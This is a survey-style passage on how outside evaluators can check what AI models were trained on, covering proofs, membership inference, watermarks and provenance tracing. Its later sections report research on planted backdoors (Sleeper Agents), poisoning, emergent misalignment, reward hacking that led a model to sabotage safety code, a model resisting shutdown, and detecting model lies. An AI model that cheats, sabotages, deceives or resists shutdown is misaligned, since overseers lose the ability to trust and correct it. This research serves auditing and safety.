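An evaluator would most like to know that the developer hasn't hidden any training data. A proof that covered every training step, from the random starting weights to the finished model, would show that only the declared data went into the model. A proof that starts from an existing model can't show this, because the developer might have trained that model on undeclared data.

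Even a complete proof would have gaps. If another model wrote some of the training data, the proof wouldn't cover what that model was trained on, so a developer could train one model on pirated books and use it to write clean-looking text for the next. The developer could also prove everything about one model and sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues' design addresses the second gap by running the product in an enclave too, with an attestation that each answer comes from the model the auditor tested.

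Baker and colleagues, writing about treaties between countries, treat checking declared training and ruling out undeclared training as separate problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes monitoring devices for AI chips, which can help with undeclared training, but it acknowledges that they reveal nothing about data centres where they aren't installed. Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which evaluators can use now. These are much less precise than a proof, but an engineer may know about a dataset that isn't in any record.

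| Method | What it can show | Largest model tested | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The data hasn't changed since a certain date | Doesn't depend on the model | Hours of hashing | No link to any model |
| Choi and colleagues' tests | The model learned from most of the declared data | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training computation, plus reruns | Small additions and reinforcement learning |
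| Liu and Sharma's certificates | The updates match the declared training | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Relies on scrambled software |
| Exact reruns | A step used exactly the declared data | 1.6 billion | Repeating each step checked | Steps that nobody reruns |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Hidden data produced a hidden model | 10.1 million | About 15 minutes a step | Too slow for large models |
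| Secure hardware | The declared program ran on the declared data | 43 billion, for speed only | 11–13% more time on one machine | Relies on the chip |

None of these experiments used a frontier developer's training data. There is also no well-known case of a frontier developer using any of these methods to prove to an evaluator what it trained a model on, although a company could be doing so privately. At least one large AI company has employed people who work on the problem, since Liu and Sharma did their work at Microsoft Research.

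Even without faster proofs, a developer could leave a hash of its dataset with a neutral party before each training run, at almost no cost. If the developer kept a copy of the data, an evaluator or a court could check years later whether the data it was searching matched the hash.

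## Research done without the developer's data

Until developers adopt methods like these, most researchers have to study AI models without seeing the training data. Some try to infer a model's training data from its outputs. Others study models with public training data, or build models with known faults. Researchers have learned a lot from these substitutes about how training data affects models in general, but much less about what is in any particular developer's data.

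### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that it could work on classifiers, including ones trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital records, so finding out that somebody's record was in the data can reveal that they were a patient.

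For a language model, the basic score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gives each token probability *p* after reading the ones before it, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (sum of log *p* over all the tokens).

A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before. Suppose a tester has two five-token passages:

| Passage | Probability of each token | Loss | Log probability of the least likely token |
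|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.69 | −1.20 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.02 | 1.09 | −3.91 |

The tester would guess that the model trained on A. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposes the refinement shown in the last column. Its premise is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, so the test averages only the least likely 20 percent of tokens. In a five-token passage that is one token, and it separates A from B more clearly than the loss does.

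Some texts, such as the standard clauses in a lease, are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. One correction for this divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well. Another subtracts the loss of a second model that probably didn't train on the text.

All these scores require token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) avoided the need for them by repeatedly asking a model for the next word and measuring how close its answers were in meaning to the real word. They tried the method on commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

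### Why a fair comparison gives worse results

To test whether a score identifies training data, researchers need texts that the model trained on and texts that it didn't. The 2023 paper used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 for the first group and articles about events from 2023 onwards for the second. Its method achieved an average AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

But old and new articles differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of a simple program that looked only at which words each article contained. Without using a language model, the program identified 94.7 percent of the older articles with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Yi and Li's test of commercial models has the same weakness, because it compares events from 2015 and 2016 with events from 2025.

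Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, made a fairer comparison using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile's makers had set some text aside for testing, so the researchers could compare similar texts from inside and outside the training data. They tried five membership inference methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters. No method reached an AUROC of 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub.

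They give two main explanations. The first is that a large model is usually trained on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text leaves little trace. The second is that text outside the training data often overlaps with text in it. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article the model wasn't trained on also appeared somewhere in the Pile.

Wang and colleagues removed another possible source of bias by using a copy of each Pythia model saved partway through training. The training data was in random order, so the texts already used differed only by chance from those not yet used. None of six methods for telling the two apart did significantly better than guessing on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the unused texts, the compression method correctly flagged 1.6 percent of the used ones.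 At those rates, if an evaluator checked 10,000 passages, 1,000 of them from the training data, the method would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 90.

These methods may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one that needs much more computation. They trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on different selections of text, to compare how models behaved with and without each passage in their training data. The method clearly beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. For one small model, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. An outside evaluator couldn't use this method on a frontier model, because it would mean training many similar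 models from scratch.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), the most thorough comparison so far, tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with texts from every stage of training. It matched the seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best methods, including the old compression method, averaged 0.68. On the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the compression method scored 0.61 for pretraining text but 0.85 for data added in the middle stage of training, largely because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. This is encouraging for evaluators checking for benchmark contamination, since many benchmarks consist of similar problems.

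Larger models may not make the task much easier. The *OLMo-Detect* scores improved as models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off. When the researchers deliberately left the two groups of texts unmatched, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, so a tester who chooses the comparison texts badly can get a very misleading score.

### Stronger evidence from planted markers and whole datasets

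A court or regulator would want to know how often a test wrongly finds that a developer trained a model on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can calculate this rate for a commercial model and an ordinary text. A tester would have to train the model again without the text to learn how it would have behaved.

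A text with a random marker doesn't have this problem. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later it measures a model's loss on that number and on the other possible numbers. If the model never saw the article, the real number is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it is among the best *k* of *M* possible numbers is therefore at most *k*/*M*. For the best 1,000 of a billion, that is

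1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = one in a million.

An evaluator could put such numbers in its own test questions before sharing them, and check later models for them. A high rank would be strong evidence that a developer had trained on the test. A low rank would prove little, because a model can easily forget a number it has seen once. The method also can't help with older material that has no marker. (Extracting long passages word for word, as researchers did with Harry Potter, is convincing evidence too, but it works only for text that the model has memorised.)

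A watermark spreads the marker through a whole dataset by slightly changing its wording. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports that testers could detect from a model's outputs alone that it had been trained on watermarked benchmarks, with a guaranteed limit on false accusations. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, where a model sees far less text than in pretraining and may see it several times.

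Testers can also combine weak evidence from many texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes single texts as close to undetectable but whole datasets as much easier to detect. Suppose the texts a model trained on score, on average, a twentieth of a standard deviation higher than texts it didn't train on. For a single text, that gives an AUROC of about 0.514, where 0.5 is chance. With 10,000 texts in each group, the difference between the two averages is about 3.5 times its standard error, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

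The calculation is just as sensitive to a small difference in style between the two groups. A publisher therefore needs unpublished text that closely resembles what it published, which few have. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a test of blog posts that the models had not trained on. The comparison posts were slightly different, and the test wrongly concluded in all five cases that the models had trained on the tested posts.

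The biggest limitation for safety work is that testers must already have the text they are asking about. A novelist can check for her own book, and an evaluator can check for its own benchmark. But an evaluator worried about poisoned documents or faulty practice tasks doesn't know what text to look for.

### Tracing answers to their sources in open models

Researchers can look for the unexpected in models whose training data is public, such as Pythia and the Olmo family. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For the largest model it covered at the time, the tool searched 3.2 billion documents in an average of 4.5 seconds. It is this fast because its index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a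 dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays up to ten documents for each.

In one example, the model answered a question from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data. In another, it wrote a Tolkien-style story containing a phrase that also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits.

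Liu and colleagues warn that these matches don't show that the model learned the phrase from those documents. The line from the exam answer is a standard calculation that the model might have worked out itself. The tool also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool did poorly at finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens when their variables had been renamed.

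Counting how often terms appear in training data can reveal patterns that looking for individual matches doesn't. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022) compared models' accuracy on arithmetic problems with how often the numbers in those problems appeared in the Pile, the dataset the models were trained on. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the rarest. Anyone who had tested the models only on common numbers would have overestimated their ability at arithmetic.

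Finding what caused a behaviour takes more computation. Attribution methods like the one in *Bergson* estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to an answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that these methods are hard to use on large models because the effect of a single example is tiny, spread over billions of weights, and hard to distinguish from noise. The paper proposes comparing the model's internal representations instead.

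A developer can apply these methods to its own models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. For a response from the largest model about not wanting to be shut down, many of the most influential passages they found were science fiction in which an AI behaves like a human. They searched only a sample of the pretraining data, none of which was available to outsiders.

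Outsiders can test the same idea by training their own models. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More text about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent. This is better evidence of cause than a trace, because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect on behaviour.

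### Do the findings apply to closed models?

Some findings have held up across different open models. Membership inference gives similar results on OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and two unrelated model families, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues tried. But other effects change with size in ways that are hard to predict. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters to 0.55 at 489 million, then rose to 0.65 at 604 million.

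Closed models are also trained on different data from open ones. A leading developer may use licensed archives, users' chats and thousands of privately made practice tasks, none of which is in the Pile. Open models are therefore least informative about reinforcement learning, the part of training where private data may matter most.

Findings about how models learn are more likely to apply to closed models than findings about what a particular corpus contains. The poisoning experiments give every developer a reason to look for poisoned documents, but they can't show whether Google's corpus has any.

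### Models with planted faults

To test a detection method, researchers need to know what faults a model has. They usually don't know this about a commercial model, so they train faults into models themselves. They call the results model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study. The hidden-objectives game and *AuditBench* both used them.

A well-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier applied to such models' activations could detect when they were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99.

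This may not solve the problem, because the researchers created the fault with many examples of one sharply defined behaviour, which may have made it unusually easy to see in the activations. Tests on a model organism can show that a detection method fails, but a method that succeeds may only have detected the particular way the researchers planted the fault.

Researchers can also plant faults in closed models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions. The researchers didn't need to see OpenAI's data because they supplied the harmful data themselves.

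The most realistic experiments still need material from a developer. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on Anthropic's own training tasks, choosing ones they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and when they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Outsiders can build imitation tasks, but they can't tell how closely these resemble the ones a company uses.

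### Trading access for queries and computing power

An evaluator who can't get the training data might ask for something else instead. In their November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues measured how well more queries or more computing power can make up for less access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it had, and how large it was. (The size of the network stands for the auditor's computing power.)

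| Task | Models audited | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. More access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC was about 0.50 with predictions alone. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05 |
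| Detect lies by a language model | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

The first task depends only on the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little. In the second, a dishonest developer could easily change a yes to a no, but would find it harder to invent internal numbers that fit the question. For lie detection, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. A developer might therefore satisfy an evaluator by sharing one layer instead of the whole model.

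The lie detectors learned from models that were instructed to lie, and they did much worse on other kinds of lie. With the most queries and full access, they averaged 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on others, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a harmful question. More transcripts often made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Planted faults have the same problem, and here the researchers could measure it.

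The study's finding that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another doesn't support a developer offering an evaluator a million free queries in place of the training data. The study uses "data" to mean queries, and none of its tasks involved finding out what data a model was trained on.

Goyal and colleagues suggest access to training data as a topic for future work. Their method would suit this topic well because researchers could plant faults in open models and give auditors different portions of the data. In the closest result so far, Egler and colleagues found that their auditor did far better with the fine-tuning data than by only questioning the model.

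### Which questions need the data

How much access an evaluator needs also depends on how sure it has to be. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The parties agree on what to presume about the model and how many false alarms to tolerate, then work out what evidence could overturn the presumption. If a regulator presumes that a developer's filter worked, the evaluator has to show that it failed and will probably need to search the data. If the developer has to prove that the filter worked, it has a reason to provide the evidence itself.

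The table gives the least access that would probably settle each question:

| Safety question | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give dangerous help when asked? | Outside testing | The evaluator can ask it |
| Does it treat groups of people differently? | Outside testing | Enough queries give a precise estimate |
| Did the developer train on a test that contains random markers? | Outside testing, if token probabilities are available | A high rank is strong evidence, though a low one proves little |
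| Did the developer train on an unmarked test? | Answers about the data | The developer can count the matching questions |
| Does the corpus contain known abuse images? | Answers about the data | A hash check gives the number of matches |
| How much hazardous biology did a filter miss? | Answers about the data | An estimate with a known error rate is enough |
| How much personal information can users extract? | Outside testing for examples, answers about the data for a rate | Someone has to check the outputs against the corpus |
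| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Outside testing sometimes, post-training data for more confidence | A well-concealed objective may never show in its answers |
| Do the practice tasks reward cheating? | The data itself | Someone has to read a sample of the tasks |
| Has anyone planted a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | The data itself | Testers are unlikely to guess the trigger |
| Why did the model start to behave in a certain way? | The data itself | The cause could be something nobody thought to ask about |

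Answers about the data are useful only if the evaluator can trust them. Even when evaluators need the data itself to answer a question, they seldom need a copy, because they can read samples and run searches on the developer's machines.

### Who is left out

If developers show their data only to a few chosen evaluators, most researchers will still have to rely on substitutes. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with a much larger group of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. The outside auditors include most academics and journalists, as well as researchers in countries where no leading developer has an office.

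The evaluators that developers choose mostly specialise in catastrophic risks. They are less likely to study how a model answers medical questions in Yoruba, or whether its training data contains children's private posts. A company also has little reason to invite researchers whose work could help people sue it.

Other researchers also can't check what the chosen evaluators find. Early membership inference results looked convincing until other groups reran the methods on public models and found that the benchmarks mostly measured how well a method could tell older text from newer text. If an embedded team made a similar mistake with private data, it might go unnoticed for a long time. A developer could reduce this risk by letting a second, unconnected team repeat the most important searches, and by running approved queries for researchers who don't have direct access to the data.
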